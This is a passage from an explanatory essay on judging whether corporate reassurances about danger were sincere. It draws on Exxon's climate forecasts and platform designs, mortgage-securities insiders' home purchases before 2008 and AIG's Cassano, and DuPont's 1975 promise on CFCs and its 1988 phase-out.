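That test can penalise a good climate model for a bad guess about how much fuel people would burn. The second test therefore compared how strongly temperature responded to the greenhouse gases in the air:

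warming for doubled carbon dioxide = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing

Forcing is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that human activity adds to the climate system. A doubling of carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre. Where a document gave only carbon dioxide concentrations, the researchers estimated the forcing as 5.35 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later concentration to the earlier one.

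Ten of the 16 projections (63%) passed the first test and 12 (75%) passed the second. Some were high-emission and low-emission versions of the same forecast, so the researchers also counted each graph or table once. On that basis, ten of 12 (83%) passed the first test and nine (75%) the second. This is where the study's range of 63% to 83% comes from. Passing is easier for a forecast with wide error bars, so the researchers also calculated how far off each one was:

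skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of a forecast of no warming)

If the world warmed by 0.20°C per decade and a scientist had predicted 0.15°C, the error would be 0.05°C. That is a quarter of the error from predicting no warming, so the scientist's skill score would be 75%. The company's own models averaged 72%, plus or minus 6 percentage points, for warming over time. All 16 projections averaged 67%.

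Exxon's scientists forecast warming about as well as their peers outside the company. A set of 18 academic and government models averaged 69% on both tests. James Hansen of NASA, the best-known public forecaster of the time, presented three scenarios to Congress in 1988. They scored lower than Exxon's average on the first test, between 38% and 66%, but the best of them scored 81% on the second, above the 75% average for the company's models. The 18 models are a fairer benchmark, because Exxon's average covers many forecasts and Hansen made only three.

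Nobody in 1982 could know how the forecasts would turn out, so their accuracy does not prove what the scientists knew. To judge what they believed, an outsider needs to know how confident they were at the time. Their projections had an average uncertainty of plus or minus 21%, compared with 16% for independent researchers, and that range excluded the possibility that people would cause no warming. Yet in 2000 Lee Raymond, the chief executive, wrote that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming.

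Exxon's scientists also predicted when human-caused warming would become detectable. Ten internal reports and one published paper from 1979 to 1985 gave dates with a median of 2000, plus or minus five years. In 1995, the IPCC announced that it had detected a human effect. If Exxon had published its estimate and promised to accept the theory once independent scientists detected the warming, it would have stated a condition for changing its position. Instead, ExxonMobil was still saying in 2004 that uncertainties limited any objective measurement of the human role.

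None of this establishes what Raymond believed. He expressed similar doubts to both oil executives and television viewers for about a decade, and may well have meant them. If he did, outsiders could have learned as little from his sincerity as from Weissman's at Philip Morris, because his opinion had not followed the forecasts of his own company's specialists.

### Higher decks and protected pipelines

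Oil companies also had to decide how high to build their platforms. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Oil braced for global warming while it fought regulations* compared the industry's engineering plans with its lobbying and found that several large projects included precautions against climate change.

In 1989, Shell announced that it was redesigning Troll, a $3 billion gas platform for the North Sea, because it expected global warming to raise the sea level. It would raise the deck a metre or two above the planned height of 30 metres over the water. In 1994, engineers for Europipe, a gas pipeline to Germany whose owners included Shell and Exxon, allowed for more frequent storms, though they called climate change a "most uncertain parameter". After announcing the Troll redesign, Shell joined the Global Climate Coalition, which claimed in 1995 that most scientists questioned predictions of dangerous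 melting in Greenland and Antarctica.

Mobil provides the closest match between a precaution and a dismissal. In 1996, its engineers designed the Sable gas facilities off Nova Scotia to allow for a possible half-metre rise in sea level during the project's 25-year life. In 1997, shortly before governments met in Kyoto to negotiate limits on emissions, Mobil said in an advertisement that climate science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action".

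ExxonMobil replied that planning for a possibility is not the same as believing in it. A spokesman, Alan Jeffers, told the newspaper that builders of large projects routinely allow for unlikely risks. If raising a deck costs $30 million and prevents a flood that would cost $3 billion, the precaution is worth buying when the chance of that flood is above 1%, so an owner who buys it may still think the flood very unlikely. Buying a precaution shows that the owner puts the chance of harm above some minimum, which is low when the precaution is cheap compared with the damage it would prevent.

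Mobil's half-metre looks like a safety margin of this kind. It works out at two centimetres a year, several times faster than the world's seas have been rising, so it was probably not anyone's best forecast. Regulators also influenced some of the designs. Romke Bijker, who helped to write Europipe's specifications, said that the climate protections were included partly to persuade the German authorities to approve the pipeline. The consultant who prepared Sable's environmental assessment for the Canadian government said he had applied the engineering standards of the day. Shell's deck is better evidence of belief, because the company gave rising seas as its reason for the change. But the deck was never a secret, since Shell announced that reason publicly before it joined the coalition.

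The reply soundly answers the charge that the engineers' precautions expose a lie, because a company can buy a cheap precaution and oppose an expensive one without contradicting itself. Mobil argued that the science was too uncertain to justify a policy that might wreck economies. It did not advertise that there was no danger.

It is a much weaker defense of the advertisements' argument that uncertainty was a reason to wait, because the industry's engineers faced the same uncertainty and did not wait. In a 1998 publication, the company concluded that this did not seem a good time for the world to buy an "insurance policy" against warming, though it had already taken some precautions for its own facilities.

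### Warnings to investors

Investors received a warning later than engineers did. According to the Los Angeles Times, ExxonMobil first told shareholders in 2007 that climate change might threaten its profits. But a 1979 internal study had already concluded that if governments ever had to limit carbon dioxide, companies might be unable to use much of the world's coal and possibly other fossil fuels. Supran and Oreskes found this idea, that climate limits could leave fuel reserves worthless, in 24 of the 187 documents, and none of those 24 was an advertorial.

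ExxonMobil's advertisements in 2007 were changing too, though more slowly. Three of them referred to the risks of climate change but still described the science as extraordinarily complex, evolving or uncertain in places. Companies have a legal reason to be franker with shareholders, who can sue if a company hides a risk that matters to the share price, than with newspaper readers, who have fewer remedies. When a company describes the same danger more seriously to investors than to the public, the difference suggests that concern for reputation partly shaped the public version.

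A company's warning to shareholders about climate change is weak evidence of what its executives believe about the danger itself. A warning that climate change could reduce profits covers carbon taxes and lawsuits as well as storms, and an executive who thought global warming was a myth would still have to warn shareholders about a carbon tax. AI companies' filings are ambiguous in the same way, and so is ExxonMobil's practice of assuming a future price on carbon when it assessed large investments. New York's attorney general alleged that the company's accounting for climate risk might be a sham, but a state judge rejected the resulting fraud case in 2019.

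### Newer advertisements and the Supreme Court

ExxonMobil no longer denies that climate change is a risk. In *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, Supran and Oreskes (2021) found that the company had shifted toward talking about "risk" and consumers' "demand" for energy. Talking about "demand" moves attention from the companies that sell fuel to the people who burn it.

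A 2026 analysis by the campaign group Clean Creatives examined 1,859 communications that BP, Shell, ExxonMobil and Chevron published between 2020 and 2024, according to DeSmog's *‘You Can't Live Without Us’* (2026). It found that the companies had moved from climate-friendly advertising toward the message that fossil fuels are here to stay. Eco-Business' *Oil majors shifting from greenwashing to fossil fuel advocacy, advertising study finds* reports that ExxonMobil promoted carbon capture and hydrogen while stressing the dangers of giving up fossil fuels too quickly. Grist's *Big Oil has moved on from ‘greenwashing.’ Here's the new playbook* (2026) dates the industry's shift to 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up oil prices. In 2020, ExxonMobil had been advertising its efforts to make fuel from algae.

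Clean Creatives campaigns against the industry's advertising, so its labels deserve the same caution as those of any interested party. The shift still matters for judging whether a dismissal is sincere. Advertising algae fuel or carbon capture as a solution can be a dismissal, because it implies that the harm is coming under control, and Brulle and colleagues allege that the industry promoted such technologies while recognising internally that they had severe limitations. But someone can claim that the world will need oil for decades while fully accepting the danger, so proof that they accept it would not show the claim to be insincere.

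Courts may test these allegations. In *Suncor Energy v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*, case no. 25-170, local governments in Colorado are suing ExxonMobil and Suncor, a Canadian oil company, over the costs of climate change and alleged deceptive marketing. The US Supreme Court heard arguments on October 5, 2026, and had not ruled by early December. Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, reports that the ruling could decide what happens to more than two dozen similar claims.

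The justices are deciding whether federal law blocks such claims, not whether the companies deceived anyone. ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026) reports that Justice Elena Kagan compared the suit to those against tobacco and opioid companies, while Justice Brett Kavanaugh cited a "wall of precedent" that makes pollution across state borders a federal matter. Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn from the case, so the court could split 4–4, which would let the suit continue in Colorado.

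The case has not gone to trial, so no judge in it has weighed the companies' documents and witnesses as Kessler did for cigarettes. A trial could also fill the largest gap in the evidence. Most of the internal papers that researchers have studied predate 1990, but files from the next fifteen years, when the advertisements ran, would best show what executives believed.

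## Mortgage securities: insiders who believed the reassurance and were wrong

The people who built and sold mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis also bought homes for themselves, and US public records show what they bought, when, and often at what price. These records have an advantage over company memos as evidence of belief, because few people buy a house to impress a manager or a court. Economists used the records to test whether insiders had expected the housing crash, and found that the average insider had not.

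In securitisation, a lender sells its home loans to a bank, which pools thousands of them and sells investors the right to the borrowers' repayments. The bank divides that right into layers called tranches. Losses fall on the junior tranches first, so rating agencies gave many senior ones their top grade, AAA, even when the loans were subprime (made to borrowers with weak credit records). Banks also pooled tranches from many deals into new securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which they divided in the same way.

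This design protects senior investors as long as only a few borrowers default at once. A nationwide fall in house prices could make many default together, and the losses would then reach the senior tranches. In August 2007, the insurance company AIG was still dismissing that danger. Its chief risk officer, Bob Lewis, told investors that house values would have to fall to "depression proportions", with unprecedented defaults, before AIG's AAA and AA investments suffered (*Q2 FY2007 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2007). House prices across 20 large metropolitan areas had doubled between 2000 and 2006, but by the end of 2011 they had fallen by more than 30%.

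### Reading beliefs from house purchases

To infer a belief from behaviour, an outsider needs a decision that people make for themselves and that would turn out badly if the feared harm occurred. Smoking is poor evidence of what tobacco executives believed, because they may have been addicted. Owning shares in an employer is not much better, since staff may hold them out of loyalty. Buying a home is better evidence, because a home is usually a large part of a family's wealth and employers rarely have a say in which one their staff buy. Someone who sold mortgage securities at work while expecting a crash would still have had good reason to be careful when buying a home.

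In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) drew names from the 1,760 people registered for the securitisation industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006, until they had property records for 400 people in the mortgage business. They deliberately included more people from the firms at the centre of the crisis. Most of the 400 were vice presidents, senior vice presidents or managing directors, and they came from 176 firms. Many priced mortgage securities for a living, so they should have understood the danger if anyone did.

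A boom tempts people to buy whether or not they have inside knowledge, so the researchers compared the securitisation staff with two otherwise similar groups who lacked it. One was 400 equity analysts who worked for similar financial firms and also earned bonuses but did not cover housebuilders. The other was 400 lawyers outside real estate law, matched to the securitisation staff by age and place of work.

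The first test was whether securitisation staff sold homes before the crash without replacing them. This is demanding, since moving is expensive and even someone who recognises a bubble may not know when it will burst. The second test was whether they at least avoided increasing their exposure in 2004–2006, when they could have bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one. The researchers focused on these purchases because people often buy a first home when they marry or have children, whatever they expect prices to do.

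| | Securitisation staff | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced, per 100 homeowners, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| The same, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| The same, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Second homes bought and moves to dearer homes, per 100 homeowners, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| The same, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| The same, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The securitisation staff failed both tests. They were no quicker to sell than the control groups, and in 2005, near the top of the market, they bought more. After adjusting for age and whether people already owned several homes, the researchers found that the staff made 6.8 more of these purchases per 100 homeowners that year than the analysts did, a statistically significant gap. The gap with the lawyers was 3.7, which was not significant for 2005 alone, but the gap for 2004 and 2005 combined was.

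The staff also bought more homes than the analysts by a wider margin where the bubble was bigger. In 2004–2005, they made about 22 more purchases per 100 homeowners a year than the analysts in Southern California, compared with 5.5 more in New York. The size of the Californian gap is uncertain because the comparison includes only 52 people, but insiders who had recognised the bubble should have been more cautious there.

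### Bonuses, loans and late sales

Larger bonuses could explain the purchases, since the average income of securitisation staff who bought homes rose from about $246,000 before the boom to $339,000 during it. But staff who knew that the bonuses would soon end should have bought cheaper houses relative to their current income. Instead, the average price they paid rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times income, much as it did for the analysts (2.9 to 3.1) and the lawyers (2.9 to 3.3). These figures come from mortgage applications, which often understate income, and they cover only some of the buyers.

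A buyer who expected a crash might also have arranged for the lender to take the loss. Throughout the period, the staff typically borrowed about 80% of the price, as the analysts did. In their supplementary analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the staff were no more likely than the analysts to buy in states where lenders have trouble pursuing borrowers who default. The staff also didn't take significantly more cash out of their homes by refinancing.

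The staff did sell slightly more homes than the analysts in 2007 and 2008, as prices fell, but the difference was concentrated among people who had lost or left a job. In that group, the staff made 11.5 more sales per 100 homeowners than the analysts, compared with only 1.2 more among people who had kept their jobs. Someone who foresaw the crash would have wanted to sell in either case, so the late sales look more like the result of overspending than of good timing.

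The researchers then calculated how much each person had gained or lost by trading homes between 2000 and 2010, compared with keeping the homes they started with. All three groups lost by trading. The staff lost 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts, measured on a portfolio that included enough cash to pay for every later purchase. With half as much cash, the gap doubles to about 5.5 points. The staff also did 1.8 points worse than the lawyers, but that gap could be due to chance.

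Differences among the insiders are more revealing. Those who worked for firms that issued the securities did 6 points worse on their own housing trades than those who worked for investors. People at the firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide, did 6.7 points worse than people at the firms that came through best. If the sellers had secretly known their product would fail, they should have done better with their own houses than their customers did.

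In an April 2012 draft of the study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that real estate lawyers had done better in their own home purchases than the securitisation managers. This result deserves less weight because the published version compares the managers only with lawyers outside real estate. Still, it suggests that working close to the housing market was not enough to keep people from seeing the danger.

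### What the study cannot rule out

Cheng and colleagues studied middle managers, so their results do not show what chief executives thought. They also could not see each household's full finances, so some of the managers may have bet against housing in ways the study missed. Such bets were difficult and expensive for individuals, so probably few made them.

The group's averages would also have barely changed if 20 of the 400 had foreseen the crash and acted accordingly. The study is therefore strong evidence against the claim that the typical insider knew, but only weak evidence against the claim that a few did.

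The most important limit of this evidence is that the staff were not subprime borrowers. Their home purchases show what they expected of house prices where they and people like them bought, but not what they thought of the loans inside the securities they sold.

This limit helps reconcile the study with emails, revealed in lawsuits against the banks, in which employees called mortgage securities garbage. Cheng and colleagues note that these emails seldom came from top executives. Most came from people who helped issue CDOs, the same kind of staff who were buying second homes. But a trader could think a pool of loans was terrible and still expect house prices to rise. While prices rise, a borrower who cannot pay can usually sell or refinance, so even bad loans may cause few losses. The emails are therefore good evidence that some banks misled buyers about the quality of the loans, but much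 weaker evidence that anyone expected the crash.

### Goldman's hedges and the executives' shares

Goldman Sachs comes closest to being a firm that knew about the risk and profited from it. In December 2006, it decided to reduce its subprime risk. The FCIC, the US government commission that investigated the crisis, quotes Kevin Gasvoda, a managing director, telling the sales team to sell mortgage positions "even if you have to take a small loss". From April to June 2007, Goldman was trying to sell part of a CDO called Timberwolf to a hedge fund. By September, it had made more from bets against mortgages than it had lost on its remaining subprime loans and securities, according to the commission's *AIG/Goldman Sachs Collateral Call Timeline* (2010).

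Firms that trade for customers routinely hedge, so a hedge is weak evidence of what Goldman expected. The instruction to sell at a loss is stronger evidence, because a seller who thought prices would recover would have had less reason to accept a loss. But Goldman turned cautious at the end of 2006, when the boom was nearly over, so its caution does not show that the industry knew of the danger while it was building the securities.

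For top executives, the evidence comes from their shares. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2009) found that bank chief executives did not reduce their holdings in anticipation of the crisis, showed no sign of having hedged them, and suffered very large losses. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) objected that the leaders of two failed banks, Bear Stearns and Lehman, had already taken out fortunes. According to The Baseline Scenario's *The Myth of Dick Fuld* (2009), the ten top executives in that study received $491 million in cash bonuses and sold $1,966 million of stock between 2000 and 2008, an average of about $246 million each.

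Both findings can be true, because an executive can sell a lot of stock and still lose a fortune on the rest. Someone who has already banked $246 million can afford to gamble with what remains, so the cash-outs are evidence about incentives. They would show that executives foresaw the crash only if the selling sped up as it approached. Steady sales over nine years are what a financial adviser would recommend to anyone paid mostly in one company's shares. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's result is therefore more relevant to what executives believed, although chief executives may also keep shares they doubt because investors notice when they sell.

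### Joseph Cassano's reassurance

Joseph Cassano ran AIG Financial Products, the part of AIG that sold credit default swaps on CDOs. The seller of a credit default swap, like an insurer, collects regular payments and promises to cover the buyer's losses if a security fails to pay. On a call with investors in August 2007, Cassano said it was hard "to even see a scenario within any kind of realm of reason" in which AIG would lose a dollar on the swaps. Thirteen months later, the US government rescued AIG.

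In *Testimony of Joseph J. Cassano Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2010), Cassano insisted, "I meant exactly what I said." Some of his division's decisions support him. In late 2005, after its head trader warned that lending standards were slipping, the division decided to stop insuring new deals that contained subprime loans. It considered hedging its existing deals but chose not to because it believed the older loans were sound. A manager who expected those deals to fail would have had a strong reason to pay for protection.

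Cassano also testified that he had offered to take no bonus for 2007 and be paid later if AIG's accounting losses reversed. AIG's management rejected the idea. The offer would have cost him his bonus if the losses proved permanent, so it is some evidence that he expected them to reverse. But he described it three years later, when he had a reputation to defend, and a manager responsible for large losses might have expected a small bonus anyway.

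The evidence from the weeks before the call counts against Cassano's sincerity. On July 11, 2007, Andrew Forster, one of his colleagues, told another that they faced "enormous downgrades" on what they held. On July 27, Goldman, a major customer, demanded $1.8 billion in collateral, cash that AIG had to hand over when the insured securities lost market value. Goldman then reduced the demand to $1.2 billion, and on August 2 Forster emailed Cassano the revised figures. Cassano thus had reason to know, a week before the reassurance, that Goldman thought the securities had lost value.

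Cassano's defence is that he was talking about actual losses from missed payments, and that he regarded the fall in market prices as temporary. The distinction is real, and a person could honestly hold that view. However, AIG could run out of cash to meet collateral demands long before any senior tranche missed a payment. If he understood this and chose his words to steer investors away from it, the reassurance was paltering. The emails do not establish whether he did.

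A later statement is harder to defend as candid. In December 2007, Cassano told investors that the swaps had an estimated unrealised loss of $1.5 billion. *The 12/5/07 Representation* (2010), a summary of what AIG told investors that day, explains that one of the calculations behind that figure included two favourable adjustments worth about $4.3 billion. According to the commission's timeline, AIG did not tell investors about the larger one. Cassano testified that he had discussed that adjustment with AIG's auditors beforehand and still thought it right. The auditors disallowed it in February 2008.

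Whether or not Cassano believed his August dismissal, he was wrong that the CDOs would all pay in full. In *AIG in Hindsight*, McDonald and Paulson (2015) traced what happened to them after a vehicle created by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York bought them in late 2008. At that point, none had suffered a write-down, a permanent reduction in the principal that investors could recover. By October 2014, 59% had, with write-downs totaling $9.9 billion, or 12% of the securities' original value. (These totals cover each security in full, including any part that AIG had not insured.) Cassano was right, however, that panic had pushed prices too low, since the vehicle bought the CDOs at 47% of face value and made a profit.

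The precaution had also failed to keep out the loans that the division feared, because the managers of some insured CDOs could replace old mortgages with new ones, including the especially bad loans of 2006 and 2007. Another part of AIG bought mortgage investments faster after 2005 and lost about $21 billion. AIG would hardly have behaved like this if it had secretly reached one clear view of the danger.

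### How an honest belief gets bent

The home purchases show that insiders were unaware of the danger, but not why. They may have made a reasonable mistake. Cheng and colleagues mention another possibility, collective denial. Under this theory, from Roland Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013), people ignore bad news because facing it is unpleasant and their colleagues are ignoring it too.

Bénabou's model begins with a group whose members share a project. They receive news about its prospects, and each can take bad news seriously or explain it away. Each then decides whether to keep investing effort or money in the project. Until the result arrives, they live with their expectations, which are pleasant if they foresee success and painful if they foresee failure. The final payoff depends on how good the project really was and on what everybody did. In simplified form, when the news is bad,

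gain from denial = weight on anticipation × (outcome imagined − outcome a realist would foresee) − cost of acting on the mistake

Suppose a trader gives an expected outcome half the weight of a real one. In denial, the trader expects the boom to continue and bring a gain of 20, but loses 11 by investing in a project that is going to fail. If the trader's colleagues face the facts and stop investing, a realist expects an outcome of 0. Denial then brings 10 units of comfort (half of 20), which is less than the loss of 11, so the trader does better to face the facts too. If the colleagues carry on, their mistakes will damage the firm, and a realist expects a loss of 4. Denial now brings 12 units of comfort, half of the 24-unit gap between a gain of 20 and a loss of 4. That outweighs the loss of 11, so the trader joins the colleagues in denial.

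In this model, denial is contagious when it harms other people, because each person's recklessness makes the truth more painful for everyone else. So the same group, with the same information, can settle into either realism or delusion. When colleagues' optimism helps, such as by making them work harder on a project that still has some value, the truth is less painful, and one person's denial tends to make others less likely to deny the truth. In a hierarchy, subordinates tend to adopt their leaders' realism or delusion, because leaders' decisions affect subordinates more than subordinates' decisions affect leaders.

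The model shows how collective denial could happen, but not that it happened on Wall Street. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot show why insiders were unaware of the bubble, and that even someone who weighed all the available information rationally might have missed it. Experiments can isolate a cause more clearly, and several have tested the related idea that people convince themselves in order to convince others.

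In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele report two experiments with 688 participants. After a difficult reasoning task, they told half of the participants that they could earn money by convincing other people, in a short face-to-face meeting, that they had done well. Before the meetings, all participants stated how well they thought they had done. Those who expected to persuade others were significantly more overconfident, although the people they had to persuade would not see their answers. The researchers also gave participants feedback that was partly random. The random part made some participants more confident than others, and the more confident ones were more persuasive.

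Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and van der Weele tested the idea outside the laboratory in *Self-Persuasion* (2022), at international debating competitions where chance decides which side of a motion a team must defend. They surveyed debaters who had learned their side but had not yet spoken. The debaters' beliefs about relevant facts, their attitudes to the issue and their confidence in the strength of their case had already moved toward the side they had drawn. Hearing the opposing arguments in the debate did not make the two sides' views converge.

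Random assignment matters because optimists may choose to become mortgage traders, so traders' optimism alone wouldn't show that the job made them optimistic. Debaters did not choose their side, so the task of arguing for it must have changed what they thought. Traders should have a stronger incentive to think clearly than debaters, who lose little by being wrong about a motion. A trader who buys a second home at the top of the market can lose a lot of money, but even that risk was apparently too weak an incentive during the housing boom.

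If self-persuasion works the same way in business, a seller's apparent confidence is a poor guide to safety, because selling a product can convince the seller that it is safe, which in turn helps them sell it. Such conviction also limits what regulators can achieve by making executives share in the losses. Cheng and colleagues warn that changing pay contracts alone may not prevent another crisis, since people who sincerely expect a boom to continue will risk their own money on it.

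## Chlorofluorocarbons: a company that said what would change its mind

In 1975, the chemical company DuPont promised to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. DuPont was the largest producer of these gases, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. It decided to stop in 1988. The cigarette companies never said what proof would satisfy them, so DuPont's promise gives outsiders a better chance to judge how much a stated condition reveals about a company's sincerity.

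### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are useful because they are nontoxic, don't burn and rarely react with other chemicals, but this stability lets them survive long enough to reach the stratosphere, between about 9 and 30 miles above the ground. The journey takes 15 to 30 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Depletion Greater Than Thought*. Sunlight then splits chlorine atoms off the CFCs, and the chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen. The reactions do not use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, predicted this in the journal *Nature* in 1974.

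Their prediction came from chemistry and calculation, since nobody had yet observed any ozone loss. Because CFCs rise so slowly, many years' worth would already be on their way up by the time instruments detected any damage.

### The promise and the doubts

DuPont made its promise in a *New York Times* advertisement on June 30, 1975. *Du Pont*, an undated case study by critics of the company, quotes it as "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history of DuPont's strategy, quotes a different version that appeared in *Physics Today* that October, which required "credible research" demonstrating "a significant threat to health or the environment". The October version covers more kinds of harm but requires the threat to be significant, so the wording of the condition varied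 within four months.

DuPont was openly sceptical. Its critics quote a trade magazine in which the company's chairman called the ozone theory "a load of rubbish" two weeks after the advertisement. The remark doesn't fit well with Maxwell and Briscoe's description of Irving Shapiro, the chairman at the time, as someone who thought public resistance usually backfired.

In a more typical statement, from 1979, DuPont pointed out that nobody had ever detected any ozone depletion. This was true, and Resources' *Aerosol Sprays* had made the same point in the 1970s. But scientists expected the loss to be gradual, so a failure to detect it by 1979 was about as likely if the theory was right as if it was wrong (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

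The company also paid for research that could have proved it wrong. It and other manufacturers contributed $3–5 million to studies by academic scientists, and it told Congress that regulators could safely wait two or three years for answers. This counts in favour of its sincerity, but Rowland told Linden (1993), in *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield*, that DuPont had challenged him at every turn and he thought its aggressiveness had a chilling effect on other scientists.

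The US government set a clearer condition that year. *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response* (Environmental Law Reporter, 2011) describes a task force of 13 federal agencies that reviewed the research for four months and recommended restricting CFCs if a National Academy of Sciences study confirmed its assessment. The Academy upheld Molina and Rowland's conclusions in 1976, according to a Clinton White House account, and two years later the United States banned nonessential CFC sprays. DuPont kept making CFCs for refrigeration, foam and other uses.

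### Substitutes and a "mature" market

DuPont spent the late 1970s looking for CFC replacements. Linden puts the cost at $15 million, and Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, at about $70 million. The company stopped almost all of this work soon after Ronald Reagan won the 1980 presidential election, when further regulation looked unlikely.

The scientific case also seemed to be weakening. A 1981 industry assessment, published by the UN Environment Programme, lowered the predicted long-run ozone loss from about 10% to 6%. By 1983, the Academy's estimate was 2–4%. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, argued that the substitutes could not compete on price anyway.

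DuPont might have cut this research because it thought CFCs were safe or because it saw no new rules coming. Either way, the cut suggests that DuPont did not expect the condition to be met soon, since a company that thought it might have to keep its promise would have wanted something else to sell. But Heckert recalled in an interview (Heckert and Bohning, *Richard E. Heckert*, 1994) that DuPont had worked on alternatives "all during that period", which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts.

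DuPont also influenced the forecasts its promise depended on. The Academy's 1983 report suggested that ozone loss might be less severe if CFC production stayed flat, and DuPont's representatives told scientists that the market was "mature". When the atmospheric chemist Ralph Cicerone said in 1984 that the market was growing, a DuPont manager called his figures scandalously wrong. Cicerone was right, and output grew by about 7% a year.

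Robert Watson, a NASA scientist who had believed the reassurances, later accused the industry of "stating lies". DuPont officials replied that they had not known about the growth until 1986. One of them explained that production looked flat if you smoothed the data from 1980 to 1983, a period that included a deep recession. In March 1983, a trade journal had predicted growth of 4–5% a year, so the company had reason to know better. Still, its managers may have honestly read the figures in the way that suited them.

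### From limits to a phase-out

In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. In June 1986, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, modelled the effects of growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted their advice to limit production.

DuPont announced its new position in September 1986, in a statement it circulated with a letter dated September 26. It still saw no immediate hazard at current emission levels, and by its own account the 1975 condition had not been met. But it now expected the main scientific questions to remain open for many years, perhaps decades, and concluded that limiting worldwide emissions would be "prudent". It had long treated such uncertainty as a reason to wait.

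In September 1987, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production by the end of the century. That month, research aircraft flew into the ozone hole. The chemistry magazine C&EN (1988) reported that chlorine monoxide, a product of the ozone-destroying reactions, rose to about 500 times its normal level as ozone fell sharply.

In February 1988, three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, according to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. On March 4, Heckert refused. He wrote that DuPont stood by its 1975 commitment, but that the evidence did not point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". He added that nobody could measure how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone.

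On March 15, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists led by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter. On March 24, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

### What the promise was worth

DuPont took nine days to act by one measure, or almost 12 years if counted from 1976, when the Academy upheld the theory. Heckert later said the company made the decision three days after receiving the study, which is possible if it announced the decision later. Molina and Rowland published their theory only in 1974, so the "nearly two decades" of evasion described in INSEAD's business school case study *DuPont's Choice* (2026) is too long.

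These answers differ because the promise did not specify which evidence would count. It also named no judge, so DuPont could decide for itself that the Academy's report was insufficient and the panel's was enough. A defender could argue that the company applied its condition literally. The Academy had relied on predictions, and the aircraft had found chlorine damage over Antarctica, where few people live. The panel was the first to report losses over heavily populated regions, which came closer to showing a health hazard. A critic could reply that readers of the 1975 advertisement could not have known DuPont would set the standard so high.

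The promise also gave no deadline for stopping once the evidence arrived. DuPont set no timetable in March 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. The company later chose 2000 as its target year. In January 1990, it testified that a phase-out by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site. In October 1991, after more bad news about ozone, DuPont adopted 1996 as its own target, the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) reports.

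The promise may still have had some effect. Heckert had repeated it only 11 days before the panel reported, so demanding a new kind of proof would have been embarrassing. But nearly 19 billion pounds of CFCs had left the world's factories between 1978 and 1988.

### Why DuPont reversed

DuPont says it followed the evidence. McFarland (2007), in *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D*, told Congress that the company had relied on its own evaluation of the science and on the scientific consensus in the panel's report. The timing supports this, and DuPont went further than regulators required. Within days of the report, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said he did not expect additional controls on US production.

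McFarland was the only industry member of the panel. If he had shared its findings with Heckert before March 4, the refusal to the senators would look much worse. His membership alone does not show that he did, since panel members may have had to keep the results confidential.

The evidence was weaker in 1986, when DuPont first accepted limits, and the threat of regulation explains more of that decision. *Clean Air Warrior*, from NRDC, the environmental group that sued the EPA, recounts that the agency settled by agreeing to decide by 1986 whether to regulate domestic production. Steed and the director of the industry's lobbying alliance thought strict US rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. American producers had already lost an estimated 20% of the global market because of the US ban on CFC sprays, so they preferred a treaty that would also bind their foreign rivals. In 1988,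 DuPont's managers recognised that the panel's findings would speed up regulation. We therefore can't tell from the timing of the phase-out whether DuPont was responding to the evidence or to the rules it was likely to bring.

Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on commercial advantage. The most common CFCs had become cheap commodities that earned little profit, and the companies expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Few rivals could make the substitutes, but most customers wouldn't pay that much unless governments restricted the old gases. According to DuPont's critics, the head of its CFC division saw "tremendous market potential" in the coming rules.

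However, DuPont was giving up a dominant position in a $2.7 billion market without knowing whether it would lead the market for substitutes. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that the company's main replacements were at least five years away and still had to pass safety tests. One promising solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. Commercial advantage is a better explanation for DuPont's willingness to leave the business than for its decision to announce its exit that week.

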